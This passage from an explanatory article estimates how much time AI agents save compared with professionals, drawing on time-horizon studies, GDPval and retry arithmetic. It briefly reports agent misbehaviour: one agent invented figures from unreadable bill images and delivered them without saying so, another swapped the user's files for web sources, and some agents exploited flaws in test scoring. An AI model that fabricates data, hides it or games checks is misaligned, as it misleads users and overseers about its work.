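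|---|---|---|---|
| Rotate a triangle | 1.1 s | 89 s | failed |
| Create a task in a project planner | 1.6 s | 26 s | 33 s |
| Show workout statistics | 0.9 s | 10 s | 6 s |
| Create a week's exercise plan | 14 s | 230 s | 1,271 s |

Comet is a commercial browser agent from Perplexity, and BrowserGym is a research system that ran GPT-5 mini in this test. The systems differ in more than how they reach the page, so the ratios don't measure the effect of VOIX alone. The test also used sites that developers had built for VOIX. On other sites, someone would have to add the tools and maintain them, and an agent would still need the screen for anything the developers left out.

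## Agents and experts timed on the same tasks

The human times for OSWorld came from students who were new to the software. A few groups have instead compared agents with paid professionals on the same tasks. Most of this evidence comes from programming, where a script can check whether the result works.

### What a time horizon measures

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* is the best-known comparison of agents with skilled people. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, first measures how long each task takes a person. It pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years of relevant experience on average, to do the task as quickly as they can. They usually get the same instructions and tools as the agents. METR defines the task's length as the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts. If two people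 succeed in 2 hours and 8 hours, the task's length is 4 hours, whereas the ordinary average is 5.

METR then runs the agent six times on each task and fits a curve that predicts its chance of success from the task's length. A curve of this kind has the form

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ H)^k)

where t is the task's length, H is the 50% time horizon, and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals H, the chance is one half. METR also reports 80% horizons, which are shorter. If k were 1, the 80% horizon would be a quarter of H.

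This formula doesn't include the agent's running time, so an agent with a 16-hour horizon might take one hour or ten to do a task that takes a professional 16 hours.

The 50% success rate at a model's time horizon is an average over different tasks. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

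Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The figure was about an hour in March 2025 and now doubles roughly every 3.6 months. METR considered any reading above 16 hours unreliable with its previous set of tasks.

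Estimates of a single model's time horizon are imprecise. Thomas Kwa, a main author of METR's original paper on time horizons, points out that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours. A larger set of tasks later narrowed the interval, but its upper bound was still 2.3 times the estimate.

### Several times faster than a newcomer

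According to METR, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks the agents complete. This is a rough summary of METR's experience. METR doesn't publish exact running times because they vary so much with which company serves the model and how the agent is set up.

METR says agents finish faster mainly because they take fewer actions, and only partly because they write faster. Agents can often write a program in one go, where a person would write part of it, run it, and revise it. They also need to look up fewer things. Aggarwal and colleagues similarly found that agents finished sooner in office software by taking fewer steps and writing less.

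The people in METR's comparison were skilled but new to the project, and METR compares them to a new hire or a freelance contractor. Someone who maintains a program already knows where its settings are, which parts break easily and why an earlier fix failed, so they would probably finish the same task much sooner. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* mentions an estimate that an expert in the particular field could be up to ten times faster than METR's professionals.

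A difference that large could reverse the result. If a task takes a newcomer 16 hours and an agent 4, the agent's speed ratio is 4. If the program's maintainer would need 1.6 hours, the agent's ratio against the maintainer is 0.4. The first ratio is relevant to a company that would otherwise hire a freelancer, and the second to a company whose maintainer is free to do the task.

Some of METR's other choices also affect the human times:

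- METR leaves out failed human attempts. Someone who gives up after ten hours is evidence that the task takes more than ten hours, so counting these attempts would lengthen the human times and increase the agents' lead. Kwa explains that people often failed for irrelevant reasons.
- The best engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster than the people METR hired.
- On one group of tasks, the people could use language models themselves, according to *WeirdML Time Horizons*. Without that help, they would probably have been slower.
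- For long tasks, most of the human times are estimates. In January 2026, METR (2026) had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

The evidence that agents are several times faster than experts is much stronger for tasks of an hour or two than for tasks of several days.

Agents also have shorter horizons on real work than on METR's tasks, which are self-contained and have clear criteria for success. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46% of its own research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. At those rates, agents would have an even chance of completing a task that takes a person about two hours, compared with 27 hours on METR's tasks. The success rate was 79% for monitoring a model's training but 25% for writing the software that serves models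 to users.

Naam estimates a horizon of about 16 minutes for OpenAI's internal tasks and nine minutes for Google's, at a success rate of 80%. The OpenAI figure includes his adjustment for ambiguous instructions and faulty tools. Horizons estimated from benchmark scores were 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. Some of this gap may depend on whether task length is measured by an insider's time or a newcomer's, since a job that takes an insider 15 minutes could take a newcomer two hours. But even a tenfold difference would leave a factor of three or four unexplained. The companies' tasks are probably also harder for agents than the benchmark tasks.

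### Sixteen tasks, 48 people and four agents

*How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, 2025), a study from Carnegie Mellon and Stanford, gives a ratio between agents' and experts' times on tasks that go beyond programming. Its 16 tasks draw on five skills (data analysis, engineering, computation, writing and design), which cover 71.9% of the daily activities in 287 American occupations that involve computers. The tasks included checking attendance records, modelling share prices, designing a logo and building a company's landing page.

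For each task, the researchers hired three people from the freelance website Upwork with professional experience in the relevant skill. The freelancers could use any software, including AI tools, which they used in about a quarter of their recorded sessions. Four agents did the same tasks: ChatGPT Agent, Manus, and two versions of the open-source agent OpenHands, one using GPT-4o and the other Claude Sonnet 4. This produced 48 human runs and 64 agent runs. A program checked each result at several points, so partly finished work earned some credit.

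On tasks that both sides completed successfully, the agents took 88.3% less time:

- 1 ÷ (1 − 0.883) ≈ 8.5 times faster

The paper also reports a much larger reduction, 96.6%, in the number of actions, with people averaging 981 a task and agents 34. The time figure is the better measure of speed because the action counts aren't equivalent. Typing a short phrase counts as one action for a person, while an agent can write an entire file in one action.

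The agents got much of their speed from writing programs for nearly everything, even design, where people used visual tools such as PowerPoint. A script can clean thousands of rows of data in seconds, far faster than a person can by hand in Excel, so the agents' advantage on such a task depends little on how fast they write.

But the agents' success rates were 32.5% to 49.5% lower than the freelancers'. In one task, an agent had to copy figures from images of bills into a spreadsheet, which the freelancers found easy. The agent couldn't read the images, so it made up plausible numbers and delivered the spreadsheet without mentioning this. Another agent had trouble extracting figures from company reports that the user had supplied, and it searched the web for reports to use instead. Those reports were public, so the search may only have wasted time, but if the user had supplied a company's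 private files, the agent could have produced a report based on the wrong data.

The program that graded the work missed some differences in quality. Two of the three people who built the landing page made it work on phones and tablets as well as laptops, while every agent's page worked only on laptops. A client who needed the page to work on phones would have had to add the time needed to adapt it to the agents' total.

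Dividing the work between a person and an agent could avoid some of these failures. Manus couldn't complete one data-analysis task because it couldn't navigate the folders. When a person collected the files first, the agent produced a correct spreadsheet, and the pair took 68.7% less time than a person working alone. That made them about 3.2 times as fast, compared with 8.5 times for agents on the tasks they could complete by themselves. This is only one example, though, and people who handed their whole task to an AI tool took longer than those who didn't use one.

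The sample is small, and the models are now several generations old. Current agents are much more reliable but often reason for longer. Their speed advantage could now be larger or smaller than 8.5 times.

### What happens when only successes count

Both METR's statement and the 8.5-fold ratio cover only tasks that the agents completed. Excluding failures is reasonable, since a quick wrong answer doesn't finish the task, but it also changes which tasks are compared.

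In an invented example, an agent gets 100 tasks that would each take a person an hour. Half involve spreadsheets, and the agent uses a script to do each one correctly in three minutes. The other half involve scanned bills, and the agent spends 30 minutes on each but gets only 5 of the 50 right.

| Tasks counted | Person | Agent | Speed ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 55 that the agent got right | 3,300 minutes | 300 minutes | 11 |
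| All 100 | 6,000 minutes | 1,650 minutes | 3.6 |

The agent's times are the same in both rows. The ratio is higher in the first row because leaving out the failures also leaves out most of the slow tasks. Even the second row is too favourable to the agent, because 45 of the bills still need doing.

Failures can also make an agent look faster if it gives up early. To check for this, Wang and colleagues compared times across all runs, including failures, and found that the agents took 88.6% less time than people, which makes them about 8.8 times as fast. That is close to the 8.5 for tasks that both completed successfully, so abandoned runs can't have distorted the result much.

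The check can't show how long the agents would have needed to do the failed tasks properly, because we know only when they stopped. The shared successes were probably the tasks best suited to writing programs. An employer can use the 8.5 figure to plan work that agents are known to do well, but it is likely to be too high for a new kind of task.

### Work that no model finished

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch AI, the research group that timed how fast models read, gave models tasks its own staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The models had to gather context and use tools, and the group judged the results by the standard it expects of people. In October 2026 the best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average.

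The group soon tested newer models and reported the results in November in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026). Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. None of the six models tested met the employee standard on any task, so we can't calculate a speed ratio between a model and an employee for this work. Two Claude models reached the level of a contractor when analysing a data centre, so a contractor's time would be a fair comparison for that task.

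An agent that scores 82% may still save a lot of time if a person can quickly supply the missing 18%, but very little if the missing part is the idea that the rest depends on. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and had trouble picking out the most important findings, problems that an editor can't fix by correcting a few sentences. They also relied on their first attempts. An agent that does this will finish early, and a person given more time might do better.

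### Progress against time

Many tasks have no natural end. A programmer trying to make software run faster can stop after an hour with a small gain or carry on for a month. To compare an agent with people on such a task, we can plot the progress of each against the time spent. We can then compare how far each got in a given time or how long each took to reach a given result, though only the second comparison gives a speed ratio.

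Suppose people gain 5 points an hour on a task, while an agent gains 30 points in its first hour, reaches 40 after four hours and then stops improving. The agent is six times as fast as people at reaching 30 points, which takes them six hours, but only twice as fast at reaching 40. It never reaches 50, which people do after ten hours. Anyone quoting a single speed ratio for this task therefore has to state the score it applies to.

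RE-Bench, a 2024 test of machine-learning research tasks, showed this pattern. With two hours for each task, the best agents scored about four times as high as human experts. With eight hours, the experts were slightly ahead. With 32 hours, spread over several attempts, the experts scored about twice as high as the agents. A person probably spends much of the first two hours reading the code and setting up an experiment, while an agent can try several quick improvements in that time. Those agents are now two years old, so the times at which people overtook them shouldn't be applied to current models.

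METR's more recent *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) measured how much sooner people reached the same result with a better model. Participants had eight hours of active working time to speed up a script for training a model. The researchers randomly assigned each person to work with Claude Opus 4.6 or Claude Fable 5. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, which made them 1.8 times as fast. This was a pilot study, and the ratio compares people using two different models, so it doesn't show how fast either model would be alone. Because both groups worked towards a measurable result, the researchers didn't have to decide what counted as finishing and could keep every participant in the comparison.

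### Where people become better value

The horizontal axis can show money instead of time, which is useful when a task requires expensive experiments as well as labour, because a single budget can cover the model, the computers and people's wages. Agents are often very cheap by this measure. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, estimates that leading models cost roughly 3% as much as people on tasks at the models' 50% time horizon. In the Carnegie Mellon and Stanford study, OpenHands cost $0.94 a task with GPT-4o and $2.39 with Claude Sonnet 4, while the freelancers charged an average of $24.79.

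METR (2026) proposed a measure called the *expenditure horizon*, the budget at which an agent and people make equal progress on a problem. The agent gets further on smaller budgets, and people get further on larger ones.

METR tested agents on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public project in which volunteers compete to train a small language model to a fixed standard in the least time on eight Nvidia H100 chips. Between May 2024 and April 2026, the volunteers cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two. New records often improve on the previous one by only about a second. Volunteers had already found the easy improvements, so an agent had to find something new.

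To estimate what people's progress costs, METR interviewed two prolific contributors. They had spent about 24 hours on each of six improvements, most of it on ideas that didn't work. Together the six improvements cut training time by 9.8%, which works out at 14 or 15 hours per 1%. A language model also estimated the effort behind each record from the code, and METR raised its estimates because it tended to underestimate the contributors' hours. METR settled on 16 hours:

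- 16 hours × $150 an hour = $2,400, rounded to $2,500 for each 1%

The estimated cost stayed roughly constant even as the volunteers cut the training time from three minutes to one and a half. The estimate is probably too low because it leaves out much of the time people spent thinking about the problem or discussing it. One contributor put that time at about 500 hours over a year.

METR then gave six models up to $10,000 and five days each, and the models started from the March 2026 record. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real gains. Training times vary slightly from run to run, and their apparent improvements disappeared when METR repeated the measurements. The other four models had expenditure horizons between $600 and $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 made the largest gain, about 1.5%, and GPT-5.5 gained about 1%.

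The agents' progress slowed sharply after a promising start. METR also calculated the crossing points on the assumption that people's improvements cost $1,000 or $10,000 per 1%. For GPT-5.5, these were $160 and $9,400, compared with $2,300 at the standard cost. Since GPT-5.5 crossed the $1,000 line after spending $160, it had gained 0.16% by then.

| Amount spent | GPT-5.5's gain | People's gain at $2,500 per 1% |
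|---|---|---|
| $160 | 0.16% | 0.06% |
| $2,300 | 0.92% | 0.92% |
| $9,400 | 0.94% | 3.8% |

With the smallest budget, GPT-5.5 got two and a half times as far as people would have, but with the largest it got only a quarter as far. Between the last two rows, its spending rose by $7,100 with almost no further progress.

METR compares this to picking apples. An agent that can reach only the lower branches may clear them much faster than a person, but giving it twice as long won't help it reach the top. The agents did mainly pursue easy improvements. GPT-5.5 made about 650 variants, most of them small changes to the same few settings. The project's maintainer described the agents' work as "mostly fiddling with knobs", though he liked some of their ideas, especially GPT-5.5's faster way of loading data. He would have accepted changes worth about 60% of Opus 4.8's gain and half of GPT-5.5's. One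 of the changes he rejected ended training as soon as the model happened to reach the target.

The horizons depend heavily on the estimated cost of human work. Opus 4.8's horizon is $3,300 at the standard cost but only $120 if people can make a 1% improvement for $1,000. The cost comparison also isn't quite equal. Experiments made up 70% to 90% of most agents' costs, but METR left out people's computing costs because they were small. A more economical agent would have made the same discoveries for less money, but METR doubts that it would have discovered much more.

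At equal spending, an agent and a person can take different amounts of time. At $150 an hour, Opus 4.8's horizon of $3,300 would pay for 22 hours of a person's work. If the agent spent its $10,000 evenly over five days, it took about 40 hours to spend $3,300, so the person would need just over half as many hours. But the agent runs through the night, so it would finish before the end of its second day, while a person working eight hours a day would finish late on the third.

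### Coding, optimization and judgment in November 2026

An expenditure horizon exists only if agents stop making progress sooner than people do. METR expects this to stop being true eventually. After that, the two curves won't cross, and a company choosing between agents and people could simply compare what each costs for another 1% improvement.

Kinniment and colleagues reported in November 2026 that models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimization tasks. In 2024, people given a full working day could expect to overtake the agents, but on tasks like these they now usually can't, at least in the time METR gave them. The NanoGPT result from July doesn't contradict this, because the models in that experiment were older and were competing with specialists who had spent hundreds of hours on one problem. METR's professionals usually come to a task with little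 or no background.

The models did worse when the task required judgment. In one test, they had to design new ways of evaluating AI, and METR's researchers found none of the designs useful, according to a report in MIT Technology Review relayed by Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. One likely reason is that developers train models heavily on problems with answers that a computer can check. They can't easily do the same for choosing a research direction, because it may take months to find out whether the choice was good.

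## Failed attempts and retries

Premise 4 of the argument that fast text leads to fast work is that the model's first attempt is good enough. When it isn't, the time lost depends on how long the user takes to notice and what they do next.

### One try, then by hand

Suppose a person would take H minutes to do a task. An agent takes t minutes, checking its result takes c minutes, and the result is good enough with probability p. If it fails the check, the person throws it away and does the task by hand. The average time to an accepted result is

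t + c + (1 − p)H

The speed ratio is H divided by this total. With one try, the ratio can't exceed 1 ÷ (1 − p), the value it would reach if t and c were zero. The limit is 2 for an agent that succeeds half the time and 10 for one that succeeds 90% of the time. This is Amdahl's law again, with the failed tasks as the part that doesn't speed up.

Take a task that needs two hours of a person's time, and an agent that finishes in 10 minutes and succeeds half the time. Checking takes 15 minutes:

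- 10 + 15 + 0.5 × 120 = 85 minutes
- 120 ÷ 85 ≈ 1.4

The agent runs 12 times faster than the person but delivers an accepted result only 1.4 times faster. Doubling the agent's speed would raise the second figure to 1.5, while raising its success rate to 75% would raise it to 2.2.

The average is 85 minutes, but half of the tasks take 25 minutes and the other half take 145, which is longer than doing them by hand from the start. Someone with a deadline in two hours might reasonably do the task by hand, even though the agent is faster on average.

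The agent saves time on average only if p is greater than (t + c) ÷ H, which is 21% in this example. The formula understates the time saved when a failed draft is still useful. If the person could repair each failure in 30 minutes, the average would fall to 40 minutes and the ratio would rise to 3.

The comparison favors people by assuming that they always succeed. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* uses a curve fitted to the results of METR's paid professionals, which puts their success rate at 22% on 16-hour tasks. METR considers this a weak guide to what people can do, because the participants had little incentive to finish long tasks. In the two-hour example, if counting people's failures raised their average time to 150 minutes, the agent's ratio would rise from 1.4 to 1.5, and the limit would stay at 2.

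### Trying again

After a failure, the user can run the agent again instead of taking over. If every attempt has the same chance of success, whatever happened before, and the check is perfect, the average time X satisfies

X = t + c + (1 − p)X

which gives X = (t + c) ÷ p. In the example that is 50 minutes, a ratio of 2.4. A user who allows two tries before taking over would need 67.5 minutes on average:

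- 25 minutes for the first run and check
- 0.5 × 25 = 12.5 minutes for the second
- 0.25 × 120 = 30 minutes for work by hand

Real failures aren't independent. Of METR's tasks of about this length, GPT-5 always completed roughly a third, never completed a third and sometimes completed the rest. If it succeeded half the time on that last third, its overall success rate would still be 50%, but a second try would help much less often:

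| Tries before taking over | Independent failures | METR's pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85 minutes | 85 minutes |
| 2 | 67.5 minutes | 87.5 minutes |
| 3 | 58.8 minutes | 92.9 minutes |
| No limit | 50 minutes | never finishes some tasks |

If failures follow METR's pattern, a second try takes more time on average than it saves. Of the tasks the agent fails the first time, two thirds are ones it never gets right. It has an even chance on the remaining third, so a second run succeeds only one time in six, or 17%. The second run takes 25 minutes, so it is worthwhile only if it has at least a 21% chance of saving the two hours.

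Users can save more time by choosing tasks well. If they could recognise the third of tasks that the agent can't do and do those by hand from the start, letting the agent try each of the others once would bring the average down to about 77 minutes. But recognising those tasks takes experience with the particular agent, because they are no longer than the others.

Newer models probably have more tasks that they always get right. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions on a test of financial spreadsheets and reports correctly on all five independent attempts. Whether a retry is worthwhile depends mainly on how many of the other 37.5% it got wrong every time.

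Each of METR's runs starts afresh from the same instructions. A user can do better by telling the agent what was wrong, adding a missing file or switching to another model. In the bus report, the officer found that the battery prices were out of date, and a second run is much more likely to get them right if the agent is told this.

Feedback works less well when the agent has chosen a poor approach. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes giving two agents six days and thousands of dollars each to investigate the main question of an unpublished AI paper. The original researchers rejected both of the agents' papers. The agents' own reviews had identified many of the flaws the researchers later pointed out, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. They gave up their most ambitious aims within the first day and never fundamentally changed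 direction after that. Both stopped with hours left and more than half of their budget for model calls unspent.

These are only two cases, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Still, the cases are a reason to doubt that more time or more reviews will always turn an agent's failure into a success.

### Several attempts at once

An operator can also start several copies of an agent together and use the first good result. This removes the wait for a second run, although someone still has to check the results. With two copies in the two-hour example, and a person who looks at the second result only if the first is bad, METR's pattern gives:

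- 10 minutes for both runs
- 15 + 0.5 × 15 = 22.5 minutes of checking
- 5/12 × 120 = 50 minutes of work by hand

The total is 82.5 minutes, slightly less than with one try, whereas starting a second try after the first had failed made the total slightly longer. The extra copy now adds only the time to check it, and 15 minutes of checking is worthwhile for a one-in-six chance of saving 120 minutes. A third copy isn't worth checking, because after two failures its chance of success would be only one in ten.

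Parallel attempts help most when a program can check the results almost instantly, as when a test shows whether a piece of code works. With five copies and such a check, the average time would be about 14 minutes if failures were independent. With METR's pattern, it would be 51 minutes, because all five copies fail on the third of tasks that the model can't do. Even an unlimited number of copies couldn't make this work more than three times faster. Each copy also adds to the cost of model use.

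### Errors that get past the check

So far the check has been perfect. Suppose instead that it passes every good result but also a fifth of the bad ones. In the two-hour example with one try, the user now accepts 60% of the agent's results, so the average time is

25 + 0.4 × 120 = 73 minutes

The agent looks faster with the worse check, averaging 73 minutes per task instead of the 85 it took with a perfect one. But one task in ten now ends with an unnoticed error. If each error later adds L minutes, the true average is 73 + 0.1L minutes.

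When L is 120 minutes, the time the task takes by hand, the average is 85 minutes again and the bad check saves no time. Late errors usually take longer than that to fix because other work already depends on the wrong result. An out-of-date battery price takes a few minutes to correct in a draft, but after the council has set its budget, the officer may have to redo the budget, the tender and the report. If the average late error takes an eight-hour working day to fix, the average rises to 121 minutes, and the person would have been better off doing the task by hand.

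Retrying makes a weak check more dangerous. If the agent can never do a task, every result is wrong, but each has a one-in-five chance of being accepted, so a user who keeps retrying will eventually accept a wrong one. With METR's pattern and no limit on retries, 39% of accepted results would be wrong.

Automatic checks have this weakness too. An agent can pass a test by exploiting a flaw in the scoring, so METR uses software to flag suspicious runs and has several people review them. METR has also found that agents' results are substantially worse when it judges the work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically. A success rate measured by a script may therefore be higher than the p that matters to a user.

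A careful review can reject most of the changes a model proposes, as Google's tests of its Gemini 4 Argon model show. Xataka's *Gemini 4 Argon es la nueva bestia de Google* reports that the model worked for 11 hours on a program of about 205,000 lines and proposed six ways to make it faster. Google dropped four of them because they might cause faults or were of limited use. Of the two it kept, one cut the time to prepare long sessions in memory by about 40%, and the other cut the time to load the package by 21%. The model therefore took five and a half hours for each improvement Google used, not counting review time.

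### GDPval: from 90 times faster to 1.1

Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) applied the same reasoning to professional work in *GDPval*, OpenAI's test of tasks from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US GDP. OpenAI has published 220 of the tasks, which are based on the work of professionals with an average of 14 years' experience. Experts in each occupation compared a model's work with a professional's without knowing which was which.

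The professionals took an average of 404 minutes per task, and checking a result took 109. GPT-5 took about four and a half minutes, which made it about 90 times faster. But the experts rated its work at least as good as the professional's only about 39% of the time. The two formulas then give:

- one try, then by hand: 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 ≈ 360 minutes, a ratio of 1.12
- retries until one succeeds: (4.5 + 109) ÷ 0.39 ≈ 291 minutes, a ratio of 1.39

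GPT-4o produced results over 300 times faster than the professionals, but it succeeded so rarely that trying it first slowed the work overall, to 0.87 times the speed of the professionals working alone.

The 1.39 figure is probably too high because it is calculated as if failures were independent. The 1.12 figure may be too low, since a professional can often fix a draft in less than the 404 minutes it takes to redo the task from scratch. The standard is also demanding, because a report can be slightly worse than an expert's and still be good enough for the person who asked for it.

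OpenAI said in December 2025 that its new model, GPT-5.2, matched or beat professionals on 70.9% of GDPval tasks and worked more than 11 times as fast as they did. If the model is 11 times as fast and the human times above apply, one try would take about 263 minutes on average, a ratio of 1.5. GPT-5.2's raw speed advantage was about an eighth of GPT-5's, but people would have finished sooner with it than with GPT-5 because it failed less often.

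OpenAI has since built an internal successor, GDPval v2, with longer assignments in fields such as consulting, finance and design. IBTimes UK reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 percentage points higher on it than GPT-6 Astra and wrote 22% fewer tokens. Both changes should shorten the time to an accepted result, but the time people spend checking limits the speedup. With the original GDPval times, a model that answered instantly and never failed would still be only 3.7 times faster than a professional, because someone would spend 109 minutes checking its work.

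### Whether longer tasks fail more often

The formulas depend on the success rate for the task at hand, which is usually lower for longer tasks. In METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the time human experts needed for a task strongly predicted whether a model would succeed at it. Models from early 2025 almost always succeeded on tasks that took people less than about four minutes, but seldom succeeded on tasks that took more than four hours.

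The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple explanation in *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025). If an agent has the same chance of making a fatal mistake in every minute of a task, measured in human time, its success rate decays like a radioactive substance:

success rate = 0.5^(T ÷ h)

Here T is the task's length and h is the half-life, the length at which the agent succeeds half the time. An agent with a half-life of two hours would complete 71% of one-hour tasks and 25% of four-hour tasks. Tasks would have to be as short as about 39 minutes for it to complete 80% of them, and less than two minutes for 99%.

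If Ord's model is right, checking partway through can save a lot of time. Suppose the two-hour task is divided into four equal parts, each with an 84% chance of success, and the time spent running the agent and checking its work also divides evenly. Each part takes 6.25 minutes per attempt and about 7.4 minutes including retries, so the whole task takes about 30 minutes. It took 50 minutes with checking only at the end, because each failure meant repeating all four parts. The saving disappears if the parts are hard to check separately.

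Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, found a much weaker relationship between task length and failure. They took more than 3,000 text-based tasks from a US government database of occupations and collected over 17,000 ratings of models' answers from people with experience of the job. An answer succeeded if it scored at least 7 on a nine-point scale, meaning a manager would find it minimally sufficient without edits. Making a task ten times longer lowered a 60% success rate by only 7.6 percentage points. By Ord's formula, it would fall to 0.6%.

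The table shows how the difference would affect the time saved if an agent succeeds on half of two-hour tasks. As in the earlier example, a run takes a twelfth of the person's time and a check takes an eighth. The user lets the agent try once and takes over if it fails.

| Task length | Speed ratio with Ord's half-life | Speed ratio with the flat slope |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 2.7 | 1.5 |
| 1 hour | 2.0 | 1.5 |
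| 2 hours | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 4 hours | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| 8 hours | 0.9 | 1.3 |

If an agent's success rate has a half-life, halving with each fixed increase in task length, it makes sense for users to give the agent short tasks and do long ones themselves. Length is almost no help in deciding what to delegate if the success rate barely changes with it.

The two kinds of evidence come from different kinds of work. METR's tasks are mostly programming, where an early mistake can ruin everything after it. METR also excludes collections of separate jobs, so it would count 1,000 one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. A long office task may be closer to such a collection, where a weak paragraph in one part needn't spoil the others. Mertens and colleagues show that their slope can reflect the number of steps that depend on each other, but they offer this as only one possible interpretation.

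The study's method may also make the slope look flatter than it is. The raters estimated how long the tasks would take, and errors in those estimates would weaken the measured relationship. Subtle mistakes are also harder to find in a week's work than in a ten-minute email, so the raters may have passed too many long answers. Finally, GPT-4 chose the tasks, keeping only those where it estimated that a language model could save at least 10% of the time.

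The average also hides large differences between fields. In about a quarter of the occupational groups, success rates fell clearly as tasks got longer, by 6 to 23 percentage points for a tenfold increase in length. The rest showed no statistically clear trend. Success rates averaged 47% for legal tasks and 73% for the text-based parts of installation, maintenance and repair.

The standard the user sets matters more than the task's length. On the fitted curves, models' answers to a two-hour task were minimally sufficient 61% of the time, of at least average quality 50% of the time and of superior quality 26% of the time. With the 10-minute run and 15-minute check from the earlier example, those rates give speed ratios of about 1.7, 1.4 and 1.05, so an employer who would accept an adequate memo saves much more time than one who wants an excellent one.

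These rates pool results from more than 40 models, the newest from 2025. Mertens and colleagues found that models improved rapidly. Between the second quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025, success on tasks of three to four hours rose from about 50% to about 65%. The improvement was roughly the same for tasks of every length.

### Success rates inside OpenAI and Google

AI companies now publish success rates for their own staff's work, which is less tidy than benchmark tasks. In September 2026 OpenAI said it uses an AI agent to judge whether coding agents completed the tasks researchers gave them, leaving out tasks with uncertain outcomes. It groups the tasks by how long a person would probably need. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but among successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half needed at least one human intervention.

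The company's November figures cover tasks that agents completed on their own. They make it possible to test how quickly success falls with length, because the second group of tasks is about twice as long as the first:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| What Ord's half-life would give for 4–8 hours | 5% | 21% |
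| What the flat slope would give for 4–8 hours | 21% | 44% |

The observed rates fall about halfway between the two predictions. A mixture of easy and hard tasks could produce this result even if Ord were right about each kind separately, because models would still complete easy tasks at lengths where they failed most of the hard ones.

Success rates also varied with the kind of work. With the same proportions as in the two-hour example, OpenAI's 79% success rate for monitoring training runs would give a speed ratio of 2.4, and its 35% for launching them would give 1.2. Its 25% for writing serving software would give 1.04, so an agent would save hardly any time on serving software.

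The rise since March may overstate how much the agents improved. OpenAI cautioned that part of it could come from changes in which tasks researchers delegate, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). When people learn which tasks are hopeless, they stop delegating them, which saves time, as the 77-minute calculation showed, but also raises the success rate without any change in the model. Some of the researchers also described agents' output as "AI slop" that needs close review before anyone builds on it, and the success rate doesn't account for that work.

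When Google released Gemini 4 Argon, it published a similar chart for its own staff, though for only one period. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam based his estimate of a nine-minute horizon at 80% success on this chart. He argues that the gap between benchmark-based forecasts and real work is growing. He estimates that the original *AI 2027* scenario, a well-known forecast of very rapid AI progress, overestimated how long a task agents could handle by a factor of more than 100.

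The companies' data show a large gap, but Naam's exact factors are less reliable. When success falls slowly with task length, a small error in the success rate causes a large error in the horizon. Measuring success five points too low would shorten the 80% horizon by about a third at the slope in OpenAI's October figures, and by almost nine tenths at the flatter slope that Mertens and colleagues found.

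An agent that succeeds on 80% of tasks that take a person nine minutes also saves less time than it seems to. If the agent takes one minute, and a person spends three minutes checking each result and redoes the failures, the average is 1 + 3 + 0.2 × 9 = 5.8 minutes per task, more than half of it spent checking. That is about 1.6 times as fast as a person working alone.

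## Time people spend instructing and checking

In practice, someone has to write the instructions, answer the agent's questions and check what it delivers before the result is ready for use. A model that writes faster doesn't shorten any of this work, and it can add to the checking by producing more. The argument that fast text leads to fast work leaves out this time, since its premise 5 is that nobody else has to spend any.

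### How long it takes to read a model's output

At 4,100 words a minute, Claude Fable 5 writes in one hour what a person needs about 17 hours to read:

- 4,100 × 60 = 246,000 words
- 246,000 ÷ 238 words a minute ≈ 1,030 minutes, or 17 hours

A user seldom has to read everything a model writes. If the model writes 20 to 25 times as many words as it delivers, as in the board presentation example, an hour of writing yields about 10,000 to 12,000 words of finished work. Reading those once takes 40 to 50 minutes, so one person could just about keep up with the finished work of one agent writing nonstop, but not two.

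Checking a model's work usually takes longer than reading it. To check a battery price in the bus report, the officer has to look up the price herself. On OpenAI's GDPval test, checking the work took more than a quarter as long as doing the task.

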